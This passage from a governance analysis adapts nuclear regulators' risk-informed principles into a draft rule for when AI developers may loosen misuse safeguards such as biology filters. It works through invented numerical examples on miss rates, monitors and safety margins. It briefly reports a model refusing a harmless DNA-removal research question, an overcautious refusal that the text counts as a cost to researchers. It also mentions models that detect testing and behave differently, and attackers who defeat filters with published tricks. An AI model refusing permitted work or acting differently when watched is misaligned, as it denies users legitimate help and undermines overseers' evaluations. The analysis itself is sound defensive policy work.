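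The Code's most distinctive provision requires a developer to define how much risk is acceptable and to include a safety margin when judging its models against that level. The margin should account for tests that underestimate a model, capabilities that improve after the assessment, and safeguards that people bypass. This resembles the NRC's third principle, although the Code leaves the size of the margin to the developer.

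Anthropic's first policy set a numerical margin of this kind, a sixfold buffer in effective computing power between the models it had tested and a dangerous threshold. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because it couldn't confidently estimate, with its methods, how large the buffer should be. At the same time, it extended the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six. It had finished one round three days late, and it argued that frequent deadlines led to hurried tests. If a dangerous capability appeared at a random time, a six-month interval would leave it undetected for three months on average instead of one and a half, unless a large jump in computing power triggered an earlier test. Anthropic may be right that less hurried tests are better, but the NRC would expect a licensee to weigh that gain against the longer delay. The NRC also treats uncertainty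 about a margin as a reason to keep a larger one.

### Counterparts to the five principles

The table lists the nearest existing counterparts to the guide's principles.

| Principle | Company frameworks | State laws | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Anthropic has procedures for reporting violations, but each company can amend its own rules | Companies must follow their published frameworks | Signatories follow their frameworks and send updates to the AI Office |
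| Defense in depth | Anthropic and OpenAI describe layered protections, without a test for weakening one | No specific test | No specific test |
| Safety margins | Anthropic dropped its fixed buffer in 2024 | No required margin | Explicit margin, size left to the developer |
| Small increase in risk | Anthropic limits lasting increases, and OpenAI limits those made in response to competitors; neither gives a number | A justification, but no limit | Total risk must stay acceptable |
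| Monitoring | Anthropic reports on changes every three to six months | Incident reports; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Monitoring after release |

Google DeepMind's safety case is closest to the fourth principle, but it addresses whether a model is safe enough to release, not how much a weaker safeguard would add to the risk. The EU Code also focuses on total risk. Anthropic's clause on lasting changes does address the increase. The company also says it will keep protections "equally or more robust" for basic chemical and biological weapons, which is stricter because it allows no weakening.

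Of the guide's principles, defense in depth has the weakest counterpart in these rules. Companies often describe their safeguards as layers, but none of the rules requires a developer to show that the remaining layers would still work if it relaxed one. Such a requirement would have mattered in a case like the May 2025 change.

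## Writing a five-principle rule for relaxing AI safeguards

AI developers could borrow the missing test from Regulatory Guide 1.174, although much of the guide's text would have to change. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, describes Wasil's proposal for "affirmative safety", which would require developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below preset thresholds. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) proposes strategies that don't rely on probabilities. The draft rule below applies both ideas to the narrower question of when a developer may weaken an existing safeguard. The rule and its worked example are this reference's own analysis, except where they credit published work.

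1. The change complies with the law and with the developer's published framework as it stood 90 days earlier, unless the developer openly requests an exemption.
2. The remaining layers of protection still work against attacks that get past the weakened one.
3. The safeguards stay above a preset minimum, with enough margin for testing errors and better attacks.
4. Where the worst outcome is mass death, testing rules out a rise of more than 5% in the number of serious attempts that get through. For lesser harms a larger increase may be acceptable. All increases count toward a fixed total.
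5. Outsiders keep testing the safeguard, and the approval ends on a set date or as soon as a test fails.

Take the biology filter described earlier, whose developer wants to narrow it so that it blocks only 1 in 1,000 harmless questions instead of 1 in 200. If people ask 10 million harmless biology questions a year, wrongful refusals would fall from 50,000 to 10,000. But the filter would also block fewer of the serious attempts to get help with a weapon, 97% instead of 99%. (All these figures are invented.)

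Developers have good reasons to want such a change. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher's blog post, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds to research a method of removing human DNA from patients' samples. Anthropic's earlier Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, which anyone can download. A molecular biologist graded two of the open models' answers above Opus 5's. This was only one question, but the refusal denied the researcher an answer without keeping the information from anyone.

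Anthropic has made a change of about this size. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking work such as virology and toxicology.

### Two more attempts a year

Suppose people make 100 serious attempts a year. The number that get past the filter is easy to calculate:

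Before: 100 × 0.01 = 1 per year

After: 100 × 0.03 = 3 per year

The developer can check the two miss rates by testing. With 1,000 hostile test prompts, it would expect the old filter to miss about 10 and the new one about 30, too large a difference to be due to chance. With only 100 prompts, it would expect 1 and 3 misses, but the old filter would miss 3 or more by chance about 8% of the time. The invented rates are close to what developers report. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) notes that Meta claimed a 98% refusal rate for bioweapons requests to its Muse Spark model, though such figures depend on which prompts the testers choose.

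The risk is much harder to pin down. Someone who gets a dangerous answer still needs materials, laboratory skill and a way to use the result. Suppose the chance that one such attempt leads to a catastrophe is somewhere between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³:

Low: 2 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.000002 per year

High: 2 × 10⁻³ = 0.002 per year

AI has no agreed bands for risk increases, so the guide's bands for ΔCDF can serve as a rough stand-in. The low end of the estimate falls in Region II, and the high end is 200 times the lower boundary of Region I. Moving the boundaries wouldn't fit the whole estimate into Region II, because the region spans a factor of ten and the estimate spans a factor of a thousand.

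Using the mean, as the NRC does, would not help either, because the mean depends mostly on the top of the range, which has the least evidence behind it. If every power of ten in the range is equally likely, the mean chance of catastrophe is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per attempt, and the added risk is 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ per year. If the top of the range were 10⁻² instead of 10⁻³, the mean would be more than seven times as high.

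A bounding analysis would use the worst value, 10⁻³. To stay in Region III, the change could then let through only 0.001 more attempts a year, or one every thousand years. The filter's blocking rate could fall only from 99% to 98.999%, a difference too small to measure in practice. South Texas could assume the worst and still get its exemption because the relevant pipe breaks were so rare, but the same method would rule out almost any relaxation of the filter that affects dangerous requests.

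The number of attempts that get through resembles CDF in some ways, since both measure events that come before any harm to the public. But while analysts have models of how radioactive material leaves a damaged reactor and reaches people, nobody has a comparable model of what happens after a dangerous answer.

Even the figure of 100 attempts is doubtful. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported for CNN that Anthropic had found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days. At that rate there would be about 430 a year, but the company couldn't tell whether the people involved intended harm. The narrower filter would let through almost nine more attempts a year if they all did, but only one more in about twelve years if one in a hundred did.

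The ratio doesn't depend on how many people try to get past the filter, as long as their methods stay the same. Three times as many attempts get through the new filter as through the old one, whatever the total. A developer can therefore show that one filter is weaker than another without knowing the risk of either.

### What risk models can add

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warned against stating increases in risk only in relative terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They distinguished risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, from the capability thresholds in company frameworks, which describe what a model can do. They advised using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and letting them inform but not determine decisions.

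One argument for risk thresholds is that a limit fixed in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the limit also gives the company an incentive to produce a low estimate. One suggestion is to ask separate assessors about each stage of an attack, which would make it harder to steer the overall estimate toward a convenient answer.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why nuclear methods need changes before they can be used for AI. A nuclear analyst can divide a plant into parts such as pumps and valves and combine their failure rates, but a neural network doesn't divide into parts like that, and it can fail in ways no one has listed. The paper compares assessing AI to modeling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

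Under their method, assessors trace paths forward from a model's abilities and backward from possible harms. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and record the evidence for each choice. This shows uncertainty that a single number would hide, but the filter's thousandfold range would still cover three tenfold bands. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends that an evaluator give a range of probabilities and describe how strong the knowledge behind it is. A reviewer would then see both the filter's range and how little evidence supports either end.

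The most detailed estimates so far are for cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models, each multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts, the chance of success and the damage. Nine human experts supplied estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. For the others, the researchers used a language model playing five different experts. The AI available in 2025 increased the calculated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare the two groups, the human experts' estimates of the increase could be more than ten times the simulated experts'.

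A gap that large would span all of Region II. The researchers advised against using their exact numbers for decisions, but hoped that published estimates would help experts see exactly where they disagree, which seems realistic. Arguing over whether vetting stops 90% or 99% of criminals is more useful than arguing over whether a model is "safe".

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to turn estimates of this kind into a common minimum standard for all developers. They calculated that public access to the most capable models would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks, compared with their reference level of $1 billion. Almost three-quarters of that harm came from common crimes such as phishing, and they did not count the help that AI gives defenders. Without those crimes, the estimate would still be about $18 billion.

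A large error in the estimate could therefore change the conclusion about restricted access, but not the one about public access. Vetting and other controls would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level, and the researchers had no measurements showing whether any company's controls do this.

They could not set a standard for biological weapons, because the calculation needs the number of attacks, the chance that one succeeds and the harm it causes, and none of these is observable. Experts can refine their guesses about each stage, but sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that there is no record to check the guesses against. This is the main reason the draft rule treats the worst biological misuse differently from ordinary cybercrime, where insurers, police and victims at least produce some data.

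Critics doubt that better data would be enough. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that frontier AI involves "radical uncertainty", in which people can't conceive of all the relevant events, let alone assign probabilities to them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to make risk models sufficiently comprehensive as an unsolved problem. Nuclear engineers call this completeness uncertainty, but they have decades of experience with a fairly stable technology. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that society has never agreed on a tolerable level of AI risk, so developers can adopt unverifiable thresholds that give only an appearance of safety.

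These criticisms seriously weaken a claim that a model's total risk is below some number. They apply less to a measured rise in a filter's miss rate, although a test can only cover the kinds of misuse its designers thought to include.

### Applying the other principles

The first principle carries over with one major change. An AI developer can rewrite its own framework, whereas a nuclear licensee can't rewrite the NRC's regulations, so the draft rule uses the version of the framework from 90 days earlier. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before activating the protections for a new model. Under the draft rule, that change would have needed an open exemption. The filter change would have needed one too if the developer had promised to keep its protections against biological weapons equally strong.

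For defense in depth, suppose the developer has three other layers: it vets some accounts, trains the model to refuse, and runs a monitor that reviews conversations later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such layers as independent, but independence is hard to achieve. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines how safety techniques can fail together. If the developer built the filter and the monitor from the same model, for example, a disguised request that gets past one may well get past the other.

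This can matter more than the change to the filter. Suppose the monitor misses 1 in 10 dangerous conversations overall. If its failures have nothing to do with the filter's, 0.3 attempts a year get past both:

3 × 0.1 = 0.3 per year

If half the attempts that fool the filter also fool the monitor, the figure is 1.5, five times as high. The developer can find out which figure is right by collecting the attacks that beat the new filter and running them against the monitor. AI developers have an advantage over nuclear plant operators here, because they can attack their own safeguards thousands of times without hurting anyone.

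The monitor is also a weak substitute for the filter because it acts only after the user has the answer. It can help the company close the user's account, but by then the answer can't be taken back. The NRC prefers engineered systems to inspections and manual actions. A fairly direct equivalent here is that a safeguard that blocks an answer should count for more than one that detects it afterwards.

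Safety margins need a unit, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes measuring how much time people would have to spend to find a hole in the safeguards. Suppose the preset minimum is 50 hours of skilled work, the old filter takes 200 hours to beat, and the new one takes 80. The new filter still meets the minimum, but the margin has shrunk from 150 hours to 30. The NRC's third principle would allow this, but that seems too lenient for AI, because the first person to find a hole can publish it, and the next person then needs only minutes to use it.

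A margin should also be larger than the error in the test. Anterola and colleagues describe trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models helped people plan biological work. Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the company's preset signal level of 2. The trials were small and the company reported no confidence intervals, so the true factor for Opus 4.5 could easily be above 2. Under the draft rule, a gap that small would not count as a margin.

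Monitoring after the change is possible, but it would probably miss the most important problem because the developer sees only the attempts it blocks. In an average year it would block 97 attempts instead of 99, a drop that would be hard to notice when the number of attempts varies by about 10 from year to year by chance. Users also disguise their purposes, as they did in the cases that McPhillips reported. Tests are limited too, because recent models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently.

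Outside testing can at least detect changes that a company doesn't announce. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, regularly runs 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most results stayed flat between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless prompts to 57%. The group had earlier found that the same model could respond differently to the same prompts on different days. A single test at release is therefore poor evidence of how a safeguard will behave a month later.

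The developer's request fails the fourth principle by a wide margin, because the number of attempts that get through would rise by 200%. Avoiding 40,000 wrongful refusals doesn't change that. The NRC expects benefits to be in proportion to an increase in risk, but nobody can make that comparison when the risk is uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

### A narrower request

Under the NRC's guide, a licensee can design a change to avoid the part of the risk it can't analyze, and the developer could do the same. SecureBio sorts its prompts into three groups. It thinks developers should restrict the highest-risk topics, open potentially risky research to verified researchers, and open ordinary biology to everyone. The developer could relax the filter only for ordinary biology and give verified researchers access to the potentially risky research.

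The developer would then have to show that people can't disguise dangerous questions as ordinary ones. The best test is to run the same hostile prompts through both filters and count those that the old one blocks and the new one lets through. If there are none in 10,000 prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The old filter misses 100 in 10,000, so misses would rise by at most about 3%, which is within the draft rule's limit of 5%.

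With just 1,000 prompts, even a perfect result would rule out only increases above 30%, so the request would fail. If the rule merely required "no measurable increase", a developer could pass by using a test too weak to detect one.

If the test prompts resemble real attacks, the narrower change would let through at most 0.03 more attempts a year, compared with two under the original request. Even under the worst assumption about what happens after an attempt gets through, the added risk would be 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year instead of 2 × 10⁻³. The lower figure is still above the guide's limit for a small increase in CDF, so the case for approval rests on the comparison between filters and on the other principles, not on proof that the risk is low.

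Anthropic's change in August seems closer to this version, since the company kept its restrictions on virology and toxicology. Blocks still fell by 85%, which suggests that much of the blocking had little to do with the most dangerous topics. But that figure doesn't measure how many additional dangerous requests got through.

The 5% limit is a judgment, like the NRC's choice of a tenth and a hundredth of its total limits. The rule also needs a fixed limit on the total rise, because fifteen successive rises of 5% would double the number of attempts that get through. Limiting the total rise since the model's release to 20% would allow only three full 5% rises.

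A harder problem is that the rule takes the existing filter as its starting point. The NRC also starts from the plant as licensed, but it has usually reviewed that plant in detail, whereas a developer may have chosen its first filter settings in a hurry. If those settings were far too strict, the rule makes them difficult to loosen, which gives the developer a reason to start with weaker ones next time. One remedy would be to let a developer label a new safeguard as provisional at launch and relax it under a lighter review during the first month, but not below the minimum the third principle requires.

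### Is there a base risk?

AI has no agreed equivalent of a plant's total core damage frequency. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% on stating its risk tolerance in numbers, because its thresholds described dangerous capabilities without any probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still treats the acceptable level of risk as an open question.

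This is a serious objection to any rule about increases. A 3% rise in an unacceptable risk is itself unacceptable, but a relative measure doesn't show whether the existing risk is acceptable. The guide's treatment of Region III is a partial answer, because it relies on warning signs when nobody has calculated the total risk. For AI, such signs could include a recent jailbreak that got past every layer of safeguards, a failed outside test, or evidence that the model helps novices much more than the developer expected. Any of them should block a relaxation until the developer has dealt with the cause.

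The original decision to release the model still needs its own justification, because a rule for relaxing safeguards can only keep an already acceptable system from getting much worse.

### Attackers, new models and released weights

Unlike pump failures, misuse of a model comes from people who search for weaknesses, so a miss rate measured on last month's attacks can become obsolete in a day. Murray and colleagues make the same point about cybercrime, where attackers, defenders and police keep adapting to one another and risk models need constant revision.

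Suppose someone publishes a trick that defeats the filter completely, and the developer takes 30 days to fix it:

100 × (30 ÷ 365) = 8.2 attempts

That is four times the yearly effect of narrowing the filter. If the developer fixes the problem in three days, fewer than one attempt gets through. Responding quickly can therefore matter more than blocking an additional two percent of attempts, and a good rule would require the developer to practice its response.

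The developer might offer faster repairs in exchange for a weaker filter. Anyone applying the rule should be wary of this trade, for much the same reason that the NRC doesn't let a plant offset fairly likely accidents with better protection against earthquakes. The weaker filter would let more attempts through every year, while the benefit of faster repairs depends on how often someone finds a trick and whether the company notices. The developer would do better to pay skilled attackers, tell them exactly what has changed, and give them time to exploit it before the change takes effect.

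The rapid turnover of AI models is another difficulty. The NRC can reasonably approve a fifteen-year test interval because a plant keeps the same containment for decades, but a filter that suits one AI model may be too weak for its successor a few months later.

Approvals should therefore apply to a single model and expire after a short period, perhaps 90 days. Reviewers would have to work quickly, since the NRC's streamlined review of the feedwater exemption took almost ten weeks, which would use up most of that period. Developers could save some time by building one test program and running it on each new model, but each model should still need its own approval.

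A trial can start sooner, since the NRC also expects licensees to phase in changes when uncertainty is high. If the developer gives the original, weaker filter to 5% of users for two weeks, the expected number of extra attempts that get through is very small:

2 × 0.05 × (14 ÷ 365) = 0.004

The trial would show how many wrongful refusals the change prevents and give outside testers time to attack the new filter. It would show almost nothing about real misuse, because so few attempts are expected. A determined attacker could also open many accounts until one landed in the trial group, so the developer should choose that group from established or vetted users. The trial is also only partly reversible, because the developer can restore the old filter but can't undo harm from answers already given.

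Releasing a model's weights is irreversible. It bypasses the developer's filters and monitoring just as theft does, and anyone with a copy can remove the model's safety training. Anterola and colleagues allow for this by letting the exposure from open weights exceed the exposure from public access through a company's service. The fifth principle would be meaningless for such a release, because the developer couldn't restore the safeguards when an approval expired.

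The draft rule should exclude such releases. A developer that wants to publish weights would need to make the case for the model as if every removable safeguard were absent, and to consider what people could do with it after several years of better tools. A low estimate of the probability of misuse would not be enough. This stricter qualitative test resembles the structuralist approach to a reactor containment, in which the analyst assumes that the protection fails and examines what is left.

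### Who would approve the change

The NRC's guide depends on a regulator that can reject proposed changes. Anterola and colleagues concluded that outsiders could already verify part of their cyber standard, but that no existing body could enforce it across companies. California can penalize a developer for violating the framework that developer wrote, but not for failing to meet a standard that all developers share.

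They give an example from April 2026 of why a shared standard would help. In tests on a simulated company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the full attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards at that level. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so its model's higher score did not trigger any requirement.

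Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. Until a regulator has that power, a developer could promise in its framework to get a named outside reviewer's agreement before any relaxation covered by the fourth principle takes effect. Breaking the promise could have legal consequences in California. The 90-day provision would stop the company from dropping the promise and weakening the safeguard on the same day.

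This arrangement is weaker than a license because the developer would choose the reviewer, probably pay for the work, and be free to withdraw the promise after three months. The reviewer might also depend on the developer for access to models and data. Some of these problems would shrink if several developers used the same reviewers and published every refusal, because a developer that sought a more lenient reviewer would then be easy to spot.

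For lesser harms, a developer could approve its own changes within limits set in advance. Those limits would have to be firm, as they are for nuclear self-approval, and the rule would also have to specify the test prompts, the baseline and the method of counting.

The rule should also specify what happens when reviewers can't decide. At Davis-Besse, the plant kept running while the NRC was in doubt. An AI safeguard can have the opposite default, where the old filter stays until the reviewer approves the new one and returns when that approval expires. Developers should be free to tighten a safeguard without asking. A tighter filter also has downsides, including for researchers who work on vaccines and diagnostics, but the developer can reverse it later if it labels the change as provisional.
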